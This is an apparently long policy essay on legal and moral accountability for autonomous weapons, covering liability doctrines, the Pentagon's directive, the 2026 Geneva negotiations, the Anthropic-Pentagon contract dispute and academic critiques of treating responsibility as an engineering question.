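It may be harder to show that the army broke the law. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. If the commander sent the munition to a road without checking whether buses ran there, the state probably violated that duty. If a seal failed despite proper maintenance, the deaths might be an accident that broke no rule. The case of the steel-plated bus falls between these two, because a court would have to decide how hard the army should have looked for types of vehicles that its trials hadn't included.

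Even with a strong case, the families could not usually bring it themselves. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under the law of armed conflict "depersonalized", because the injured person has no standing to claim. Their government has to claim for them, and it may choose not to, to protect its relations with the state that launched the munition. If it sues, it needs a court with jurisdiction over that state. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, and the two countries settled before the judges decided who was responsible.

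The families could try the other state's own courts instead. Human Rights Watch examined the United States, whose courts are often considered unusually open to people seeking damages. The US government has given up some of its immunity, but not for policy choices, wartime combat or claims arising in foreign countries. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued there and lost because of the combat exception. British courts have allowed relatives of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the government, though not over high-level policy or decisions made during combat. Courts in the families' own country may also be closed to them, because in 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld states' immunity from civil claims in foreign courts, even for serious violations of international law.

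### Suing the manufacturer

If the army is immune, the families might sue the company that built the munition. In the United States, their main obstacle is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*, a Supreme Court decision from 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, not outwards as the government's contract required. The court protected manufacturers from such claims if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer had warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

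Human Rights Watch expected this rule to protect most makers of autonomous weapons, because armed forces would be closely involved in their design. It also described contractors as immune from claims about wartime acts. The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed that immunity in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, a soldier, was severely injured in 2016 when a Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army blamed Fluor mainly for failing to supervise the man as its contract required. Lower courts had blocked Hencely's claim because it arose from wartime combat activities. The Supreme Court voted six to three to let it proceed, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he was suing over.

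*Hencely* concerned a contractor that provided services, so it does not directly settle claims about weapon design. But its reasoning suggests that the company's liability for the bus strike would depend on the cause. If the lens fogged because the company used a cheaper seal than the contract required, the company departed from its instructions and has a weak claim to immunity. If the army approved the software after the company disclosed that it would mislabel one bus in 500, the company has a strong defence under *Boyle*. If the contract did not address unfamiliar vehicles, a claim over the steel-plated bus might survive, because *Boyle* does not generally protect a manufacturer when the government's specifications leave the disputed feature open.

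Precise reliability targets could therefore make it harder to sue the manufacturer. If the army specifies an acceptable error rate and the munition meets it, the company can say it delivered what the army ordered. The army, which chose the error rate, is immune.

Even if the families won the immunity arguments, they would still have to prove that the munition was defective. Human Rights Watch notes that a strike on civilians doesn't in itself show a manufacturing defect. To challenge the design, the families might have to show that a safer alternative existed, and there may be none. They would also need experts, money and access to software that the government might call a state secret.

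### Compensation without proof of guilt

In 2016, Crootof proposed recognising "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state would have to pay even if nobody committed a crime. A tort is a civil wrong that creates a duty to compensate. She argued that states should be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

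She compared using such weapons to keeping a dangerous animal, which the law may allow while making the keeper pay for any injury. If victims had to prove negligence, a state could avoid paying by taking reasonable care, and civilians would bear the costs of unavoidable accidents. Strict liability puts those costs on the state, which chose to use the weapon and can improve it. This could give an army a financial reason to reduce errors without requiring the families to understand the weapon's software.

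States already pay some victims voluntarily. According to a news report cited by Crootof, the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007 to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq. Crootof thinks governments might accept a formal duty to pay if it did not imply they had committed a crime. That may be optimistic, because voluntary payments let governments decide whom to compensate and how much.

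Human Rights Watch argues that no-fault compensation is not enough, because victims are entitled to have those responsible punished and payment alone does not show that justice has been done. It calls instead for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

In a later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof argued more broadly that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, whatever weapon caused it. Her revised proposal would require states to pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), she added that special bodies such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine help only particular groups of victims.

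This change weakens the claim that autonomous weapons create a wholly new legal problem, but it does little to support the engineering argument. If the munition becomes more reliable and the army takes every required precaution, any strike that still hits a bus is more likely to be lawful, and the families are less likely to have a claim under existing law.

### Disagreement over whether there is a gap

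The British government told the UN Secretary-General that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) to autonomy in weapons. It argued that existing law governs how states develop, buy and use weapons, whatever technology they contain. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training page produced with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, uses an analogy from the philosopher Deane Baker to illustrate how accountability might work. If a dog attacks someone, its owner or handler is accountable. The person who trained it, or a neighbour who lent it without mentioning that it is hostile to postmen, may share the responsibility.

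The analogy shows that people can be accountable for something they do not fully control. But a postman bitten in Britain can sue the owner in an ordinary court, while the passengers' families may have no court that will hear them, even if everyone agrees that the army was in charge of the munition. The British statement is plausible if it means that the rules apply to autonomous weapons. It doesn't establish that someone will be liable whenever such a weapon kills civilians, and the training page itself tells developers to consider how to avoid responsibility gaps.

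Heller accepts that there is a gap but denies that machines necessarily make it worse. He points out that if a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it is not a criminal unless he suspected it might fail. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank is not a criminal either. On this view, the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger than it is with human soldiers.

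Bo replies that lawyers should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She draws on *'Mistakes' in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), which examines American strikes that officials explained as mistakes or accidents, including the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 people. An analyst can blame a commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander can blame faulty intelligence. AI adds programmers, testers and data labellers to the chain of people who might be responsible.

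Bo therefore wants lawyers to reconsider the basic elements of war crimes. They would have to decide who launches an attack when people and software both shape it, when failing to supervise a system is a crime, and whether knowledge of a risk should replace direct intent. They would also need a way to link an early decision, such as leaving buses out of the training data, to deaths months later. Bo expects foreseeability to be central to this link.

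Such a reform would make the munition's test records much more important in court, which would give an army another reason not to look for weaknesses. To counter this, the law could also require courts to consider what a careful developer would have tested. But Bo warns that opaque software may make it impossible to establish causation. Crootof's later proposal would avoid that difficulty because the state would have to pay for the harm even if nobody could explain why the munition hit the bus.

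## How rules and contracts treat reliability and accountability

Courts judge a strike after people have died, but governments and companies can specify in advance how reliable an autonomous weapon must be and who is accountable for what it does. If the engineering argument is right, a strict enough rule on reliability should make a separate rule on accountability almost redundant. The drafters of these rules and contracts have mostly kept the two separate, though they disagree about how one depends on the other.

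### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Much of it concerns testing. The 2023 version requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and to test the software again after they change it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. It must be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do.

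The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. Someone therefore has to judge whether 1,000 successful launches are enough or the army needs 30,000, and senior officials make part of that judgement. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve them again before troops receive them. Some systems that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

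These reviews could help an inquiry because they identify people who saw the test results and had time to think about them. If the munition mislabelled a bus, investigators could ask those officials why they had accepted an error rate of one in 500. But the directive does not itself make them answerable for any resulting deaths.

It also requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz noted that this need not mean approving each attack. The commander in the bus example could therefore have exercised her judgement by choosing the road, the half-hour limit and the type of target. Whether that level was appropriate would depend on what she knew about the road and the munition.

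The directive defines failure broadly enough to include human error, faulty code, enemy countermeasures and unanticipated battlefield situations, so all four versions of the bus strike could qualify. This makes sense for people trying to prevent the next strike, since they have to deal with every cause. But it groups a leaking seal with an officer who never asked about buses, even though only the officer can deserve blame.

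A separate provision requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A commander who sent a thoroughly tested munition to a busy road could break this rule even if the testers had done everything right. Here the directive treats reliability and human responsibility as separate questions, but it covers reliability in far more detail and leaves punishment and compensation to other rules. It is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it, and it gives the passengers' families no legal claim.

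### Control and responsibility in the Geneva drafts

The Geneva negotiators had a harder task, because the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The Group of Governmental Experts worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. Unofficial speech-recognition transcripts of the final week (United Nations, 2026) show where delegations saw a connection between reliability and accountability.

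The drafts covered human control, then testing and other ways to reduce risk, and then responsibility. Much of the text depended on the idea of anticipated effects. People had to judge whether an attack would be lawful based on the effects they anticipated, and the drafts prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. The United States was willing to work with these concepts but objected to the prohibition, which it considered unclear and already covered by existing law.

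The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and assists victims of war, supported the prohibition's underlying idea. In a UN-transcribed session on human control, it said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but that people must be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" the weapon's effects in a specific attack in order to control them.

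This is a different test from reliability. A munition that hits the right target 999 times in 1,000 could fail it if nobody can say where or when the remaining attack might happen, while a cruder munition could pass if the commander confines it to an empty valley for five minutes. Singapore added that the law does not require perfect prediction, because it is based on the effects people expect from a weapon's normal use. On that reading, the commander in the bus example need not know which vehicle the munition will select, but she would still need a good idea of the kinds of vehicle it might select on that road.

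The ICRC also wanted to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a warehouse may be a lawful target only while soldiers use it, and it may be a civilian building again by the time the weapon arrives. Under this rule, even if the enemy began moving soldiers in ordinary buses, developers could not train the munition to target them. The ICRC also asked for limits on the number of attacks. Both measures would make it easier to judge afterwards whether a commander had kept within her limits, without requiring more accurate software.

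The central clause on responsibility stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the clause in March in *Box V* (2026), and few delegations objected to the principle. The clause is consistent with Sparrow's view that a machine can't be held responsible, but it does not answer his argument that no human being can fairly be blamed either. It rules out blaming the munition but does not specify whether an army should blame the commander, the operator or the officials who bought it.

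Delegations also disagreed about what accountability meant. On 2 September the United States asked to delete "accountable" from the first half of the clause. The next day, Russia proposed using both "responsible" and "accountable" throughout. The American delegate wanted time to think, because some states used the words as synonyms while others used accountability for the process of holding people to account after they had broken a rule. The choice would matter if the munition struck the steel-plated bus without anyone having broken a rule. Under the narrower meaning, nobody would have to answer for the deaths, whereas a broader duty would still require the army to explain them.

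Turkey supported the clause about machines but had a more basic objection to a paragraph saying that states "must ensure" individual accountability. It said the law on individual criminal responsibility was not fully settled for attacks in which a system identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, and asked for "should" instead of "must". In den Bosch answered that the text included terms such as predictability, reliability and traceability precisely because it was difficult to establish who was responsible.

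### Four disputed words

The draft of December 2025 omitted the terms predictability, reliability and traceability. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants complained about the loss of this agreed language when the chair consulted observers in January. The terms returned, along with explainability, in paragraph 39(c) of the draft of July 2026. The clause became 40(c) in the chair's suggestions for the September meeting.

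The predictability provision was in a paragraph that asked states to make sure people could understand an autonomous weapon's capabilities and limits. The chair's suggestions made the provision stricter by removing the qualifier "adequately" and extending predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects.

Pakistan gave the fullest argument for keeping all four concepts (predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability), which it called the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. Another paragraph asked people to determine, from the anticipated effects, that an attack would comply with humanitarian law. They need predictability to anticipate how the weapon will behave, and their judgement is of little use unless the weapon consistently behaves as anticipated, which requires reliability. Later paragraphs called for individual accountability and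 effective investigations. Pakistan argued that nobody can establish who was responsible after an attack unless the designers have built in traceability and explainability.

Much of this is convincing, because investigators cannot judge the commander fairly without a usable record of how the munition labelled the bus. Engineers can help by making the munition transmit its last images and labels before it dives, which has little to do with its error rate.

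But the connection is weaker than Pakistan suggested. In the UN transcript of the afternoon session, Britain pointed out that specialists generally use "traceable" to mean that the data and logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed, not that investigators can trace a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. A perfect record of that data and logic might show that the munition labelled the bus as an armoured vehicle because the bus had steel plates. Someone would still have to decide whether the developers should have tested for steel plates and whether the reviewers should have asked about them.

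Russia objected that it did not understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It would not agree to a text that merely mentioned these terms, but it offered to help define them. The complaint was partly fair, since even specialists use these words in several ways, and Britain agreed that none of them has a distinct legal meaning. Yet Russia also proposed wording on tests to ensure that weapons were reliable, so it evidently found reliability clear enough to be useful. The United Arab Emirates took a similar but milder view. It supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability but doubted that states agreed on how to define the other concepts.

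Turkey was concerned that the clause had no qualifier. It said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that a literal reader might take the clause to require a guarantee that nobody could give for any complex system. Australia and Singapore also asked for a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia said a system had to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement on which a lawful attack depends. This standard is sensible because the predictability and explainability it requires depend on the decision. An officer who sends the munition over open desert needs to know less about its mistakes than one who sends it over a road used by buses.

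The United States went further, saying that humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and that any such requirement should serve existing rules on distinguishing civilians, avoiding excessive harm and taking precautions. In its alternative text, it asked states to test weapons to assess their reliability, including how well the weapons identify, select and engage targets, but it dropped predictability, traceability and explainability as separate requirements.

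That is surprising given the Pentagon's own rules. Its ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, include traceability and reliability, and Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The United States may still have been consistent, because it can interpret, waive or rewrite its own policy, whereas other governments might one day use an international text to judge American attacks. But the Pentagon's use of these concepts weakens the suggestion that armed forces cannot work with them.

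The United States also wanted to move a paragraph about automation bias, which the draft listed with bias in software and training data as a risk for states to reduce. The American delegate argued that automation bias was a problem for personnel and belonged with the measures on responsibility and accountability. This would separate the machine's errors from the failings of the people who use it. The experiments on supervision suggest that the two are connected, because more accurate software can make the person watching it less careful. If the army trains an operator to trust the label and then gives her ten seconds to check it, her bias results partly from how others designed her job.

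On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. The United Nations transcript of that afternoon's discussion shows delegations noting that "explainable" had been removed. "Adequately" had been restored, but only before "reliable", so Turkey repeated its concern about predictability. The United States still preferred to delete the clause but was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to humanitarian law.

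Pakistan answered that it was not seeking absolute predictability, but could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how an army that couldn't anticipate a weapon's effects could comply with the law, for instance when estimating harm to civilians. Ireland was ready to change the wording but wanted to keep the concepts for future negotiators. Peru said it would ask to restore "explainable" if others reopened the clause to delete words. The chair postponed the matter with a day left.

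### The text adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus the following evening. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer contained the references to reliability, predictability and explainability. When delegates met again the next week, Austria complained that important paragraphs were missing and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria still accepted the result as a solid basis for negotiation.

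In den Bosch told the same meeting that the text still requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. It also lists ways to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Measures on responsibility and accountability remain too, but the two subjects are in separate parts of the document, without the words Pakistan had wanted to connect them.

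An army could read the requirement to understand effects as including much of what the dropped words would have required, since it is hard to understand what a munition will do on a given road without being able to predict it at least roughly. The omission matters more after an attack, because understanding the anticipated effects does not oblige an army to keep the munition's images and labels, which investigators would need.

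The negotiators also weakened other provisions that might have helped investigators. An earlier draft said that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. Russia called this requirement interference in domestic affairs and wanted it removed. The United States said it turned good practice into an obligation, and asked for the word "should" instead. Pakistan replied that the paragraph prescribed no particular procedure or institution. Presenting the revised draft, the chair said he had reduced the paragraph to its essentials to avoid dictating internal matters, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session.

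He also removed a paragraph that would have barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Turkey had argued that humanitarian law governs the use of weapons and does not generally restrict their production outside specific treaties. The paragraph would have placed a duty on states long before any commander chose where to use a weapon, when states have the most time to look for weaknesses. Its removal therefore leaves more of the burden on the people who use the weapon.

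Before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, whether a system fits the description depends on its capabilities, not its intended purpose. A weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have chosen a particular target or group of targets, such as one military formation. If they specify only a category and the system picks a target from it, the weapon is covered. The munition in the bus example searches for any armoured vehicle, so it is covered. If the commander had sent it after a column that her scouts had already found, it might have fallen outside the description, even though the same software could still have mistaken a passing bus for part of the column.

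In its own statement at that session, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" only reflected duties each state already had. It added that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. Other states did not have to accept this interpretation, but it shows that one of the parties thought it was conceding little. A government that read the text this way would probably not give investigators from the bus passengers' own country access to the software.

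### The November conference and the Red Cross

The report left open whether its contents would become a treaty. In August, over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate based on the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Campaign groups wanted faster progress and, in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

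The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed such negotiations. The parties agreed instead to take two more years to "elaborate" a possible agreement, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reported.

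The mandate gives states another chance to restore the four words, but they would face the same consensus rule and many of the same objections. A binding text might not be clearer about accountability. If states turned the clause about machines into treaty law unchanged, an army would still have to work out which person was responsible.

The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its proposal for a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The Associated Press reported that the ICRC contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable once someone has fired it.

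Better engineering could take a munition outside the first prohibition by making its effects predictable enough. The second would apply to a weapon that targets people even if it never made a mistake. The munition in the bus example searches for vehicles, so the second prohibition would probably not cover it, although people sit inside them. Its lawfulness under the ICRC's proposal would depend on whether the army could anticipate its effects and on restrictions such as the limits on time, area and type of target. Under the proposal, better engineering could therefore help make a weapon aimed at objects lawful, but not one aimed at people.

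### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

While the Geneva talks continued, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over similar questions in a contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had won the contract, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put wording that allowed "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

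Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the time, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on research to make the systems more reliable. Separately, he argued that without proper oversight nobody could rely on fully autonomous weapons to exercise the judgement that trained soldiers do, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist.

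The first reason uses the engineering argument to justify waiting, which implies that the objection will weaken as the research succeeds. The point about oversight is different, because making a model more accurate does not create a procedure for supervising it, but people could fix this problem too. Amodei did not make Sparrow's claim that even a reliable and well-supervised autonomous weapon would leave nobody to blame for a wrongful strike.

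The Pentagon's reply was mainly about authority. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operated without human involvement. But the department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point, because voters can remove a government that sets the required reliability badly, but they cannot remove a software company. However, a company that believes its product cannot meet any sensible standard has good reason not to supply it. Requiring only that a use be lawful also does little to ensure reliability, because humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate.

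An honest warning about unreliability, such as Anthropic's, can move responsibility from the maker to the buyer without making the weapon any safer. If the army had put the company's model into the munition anyway and the munition had struck the bus, the officials who approved it could hardly claim they were unaware of the risk, and a prosecutor or an inquiry could more easily show what they knew. The company would be in a better position, because American courts are more willing to protect a manufacturer that has disclosed the dangers it knows about.

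On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The rulings concerned free speech and the government's power over its suppliers, not how reliable a model must be before it selects targets.

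Anthropic's competitor OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract also refers to the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires, so its standards for both reliability and human control are tied to the Pentagon's rules. Since those rules do not require a person to approve each attack, the restriction may rule out fewer uses than it first appears to. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood, so a later policy change would not loosen the restriction.

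Neither company's restriction on weapons prevented the Pentagon from using its models to advise officers. In his statement, Amodei noted with approval that the armed forces already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected that models too unreliable for autonomous weapons were also too unreliable for decision support. A model that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle can make the same mistake when advising an officer.

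Whether the harm is the same depends on how many civilian targets the officers reject. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are civilian. An autonomous weapon that acted on every proposal would attack all 50. If officers had the time and information to reject 40 of them, ten attacks on civilians would remain, which is still terrible but much less harmful. If they had 45 seconds for each target and rejected only five, 45 would remain, and AI Now's objection would be almost entirely right. The officers would also be in a worse position than the users of an autonomous weapon, because they would have personally approved attacks they had no real chance to assess.

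AI Now's objection therefore holds for decision support in which human approval is a formality, but it is weaker where officers can check the advice against other sources. A contract that bans fully autonomous weapons does not distinguish between these cases. It would also have to specify how long an officer has to review each proposal, what she can see besides the model's answer, and how often she must be able to catch a mistake. These are also reliability requirements, but they apply to the whole process rather than the model alone.

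Other critics complained that "not yet" is not a principle. Amodei named no error rate or test that would satisfy Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell when its first objection would lapse, and the company could relax the standard under commercial or political pressure. A temporary refusal can still be right, as when a doctor withholds a drug until the trials are complete, but a drug trial has a target set before it starts. If the Pentagon had accepted the offer of joint research, the two sides would also have needed to set a target and agree on who would supervise the weapon once it met that target.

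## What critics say is lost when responsibility becomes an engineering question

With a numerical target, an army would know when its munition was reliable enough to use. Some scholars who study how armed forces behave in practice think officials who treat responsibility as a matter of meeting such targets stop asking other important questions. These critics mostly think people could answer for what an autonomous weapon does, but can avoid doing so by talking about error rates. Sparrow, by contrast, argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what such a weapon does.

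Critics point to five losses. Victims may lose their claim to an answer and a remedy. It may become unclear who accepted a risk on whose behalf, and who decided how much error to tolerate. An objection of principle may be treated as a question of when the technology will be good enough. Operators may be blamed for events they had little control over.

### What an accuracy figure measures

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how the United States came to trust the guidance of its nuclear missiles. An accurate missile was one that landed close to the installation its planners had chosen, thousands of miles away. Lucy Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that American officials have since reinvented the idea for counterterrorism strikes. They use "accuracy" to mean both that a missile hits the person its crew aimed at and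 that the person was a legitimate target, though a better missile makes only the first more likely.

She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for air strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of the 3,341 people killed, the bureau identified 534 as civilians, another 190 as children and only 52 as high-profile targets. It listed the remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters of the total, as "other". They were not necessarily innocent, but without knowing who they were, nobody could work out how often the strikes killed the wrong people. The figures would be the same even if every missile had landed exactly where its crew aimed it.

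Software that recognises targets has a similar problem, because testers score it against labels that people wrote. The first set of training data for Project Maven consisted of 150,000 images that people labelled by hand, using 38 categories. Suchman asks what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", since a truck's shape does not show who owns it. If the people who labelled images for the munition had marked steel-plated buses as armoured vehicles, a trial would count an attack on one as a success.

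Engineers have long made a similar distinction, so a careful engineer need not confuse the two senses of accuracy. In the 1980s, critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, distinguished whether software meets its specification from whether the specification suits the world.

Suchman goes further and concludes that there is "no technological solution to this problem". Her conclusion is most convincing for strikes on people without uniforms, whom analysts pick out by their movements and contacts. It is less convincing for tanks, because hardly anyone disputes that an enemy tank is a legitimate target, and the main difficulty is recognising one. Her argument still applies to the munition that attacked any heavy vehicle with a hot engine, because somebody had wrongly decided that those features were enough to identify a target.

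### The victims' claim to an answer

After the bus strike, the army could give the families a complete log of the munition's last flight and a list of repairs. The families would then know how their relatives died and why the next bus might be safer, but nobody would yet have answered for the deaths. The log would provide what Lukas Filler, in his 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, calls traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. He says accountability belongs to a human being who must answer for what they did or failed to do.

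Filler nevertheless thinks traceability is useful. Human decisions in combat have always been hard to reconstruct, because fear and poor memory distort what people report afterwards. Software can record its inputs and the options it rejected, which gives investigators "the evidence required to hold [commanders] to account".

This supports one of the best replies to the critics, that accountability requires good engineering. If a munition errs at random and keeps no records, an inquiry can't tell an officer's carelessness from bad luck. Filler also concludes that commanders must not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand it. Whoever authorises it anyway is culpable for that decision, even if nobody could have predicted the particular strike.

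The reply is right that evidence is needed, but it is not enough. The American military knew that its own people had chosen the target in Kabul in 2021, and it still punished nobody. In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman argues against Sparrow that people's existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Even if he is right, victims' families need an institution that will act on the answer.

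Defenders can also reply that human soldiers seldom answer for such deaths. Some add Arkin's argument that machines would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* discusses this argument, and Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) describes opponents of regulation who conclude that a ban would be morally counterproductive. Crootof points out that no one is legally liable for much of the harm in war, whatever the weapon. Defenders can therefore argue that if the families would have received nothing after a pilot's mistake, they lose little when the munition is autonomous.

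That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks accountability worked well before autonomous weapons. However, reducing war crimes is different from responding better to those that still happen. The poor record of armed forces is also a reason to demand more of them, and tolerating a set rate of error could make that harder. An army that blames a pilot's mistake on poor eyesight at least admits there was a mistake. If it says instead that the bus strike fell within the limits it had set, it may claim there is nothing to explain.

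### Who accepted the risk, and for whom

Before they argued with Heller about error rates, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic had raised a problem with how those rates fall. Machine-learning systems improve through error and repetition. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023) argues that in war, improvements "will often be paid for in lost lives". If developers learn from the bus strike that steel plates confuse the software, later passengers benefit from the deaths of earlier ones. The bus passengers did not know they were helping to test anything, whereas patients in a drug trial agree to take part and an ethics committee reviews the plan.

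In another article, *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz says that treating ethics as a technical matter moves responsibility for people's actions into "functional risk management". An army risk form might list "civilian vehicle mislabelled" as unlikely but severe. An engineer can see from the form what to work on, but the form may not record who agreed to run the risk or which civilians would bear it.

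Filler proposes a seemingly simple remedy, which is to make identifiable people answerable for every risk an armed force accepts, every compromise in a design and every operational shortcut. He assigns foreseeable design limits to developers, proper use to operators, the decision to employ the weapon to commanders, and the legal framework to states. In the bus example, one named official would be answerable for the error rate of one in 500, and another for the decision to use the munition near a bus route.

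Writing down names in this way is ordinary good engineering management, and it might give an inquiry more evidence than an artillery officer's unrecorded hunch would. It would not give the passengers a choice, but civilians under artillery fire have no choice either. Simpson and Müller try to address this problem by allowing autonomous weapons only if they leave the other side's civilians safer.

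Filler adds that a commander can't escape the problem by refusing to use AI. Suppose she rejects a more precise munition because it is less proven, and instead sends soldiers who are more predictable but worse at telling buses from armoured vehicles. She has then accepted avoidable harm to civilians "for the sake of moral safety". Someone accepts a risk on behalf of the bus passengers whether or not the army uses AI.

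### Who decides how much error to tolerate

In an engineer's account, a public authority sets the tolerated error rate and the army complies with it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, suggest that standards can also change without anyone openly deciding to change them. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 armed forces use, and examined accidents including the loss of Flight 655 and the Patriot shootings. As designers gave more tasks to the machines, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. Bode and Watts say this left the operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

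Bode and Watts argue that decades of such practice have created a norm, meaning a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Under this norm, armed forces accept a smaller human role in choosing targets, although their governments seldom say so. Accidents changed some of the ways crews operate but did not prompt a broader reassessment of whether to keep adding automation. Bode and Watts warn that the norm undercuts public negotiations on human control.

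A calculation shows how a standard might slip in this way. Suppose the munition mislabels one bus in 500 and its operator has a minute to check each label. Engineers halve the error rate, and the army halves her time because there are fewer mistakes to catch. After four such rounds, the munition mislabels one bus in 8,000 and she has less than four seconds. Each cut in her time looked reasonable when the army made it, but together the cuts made her checks worthless without anyone deciding that they should.

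To prevent this, Bode and Watts want international law to set three conditions for each use of force. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it too readily. The operator must also be able to abort the attack. The munition in the bus example, which flew unsupervised for twenty minutes, would fail this test however rarely it made mistakes.

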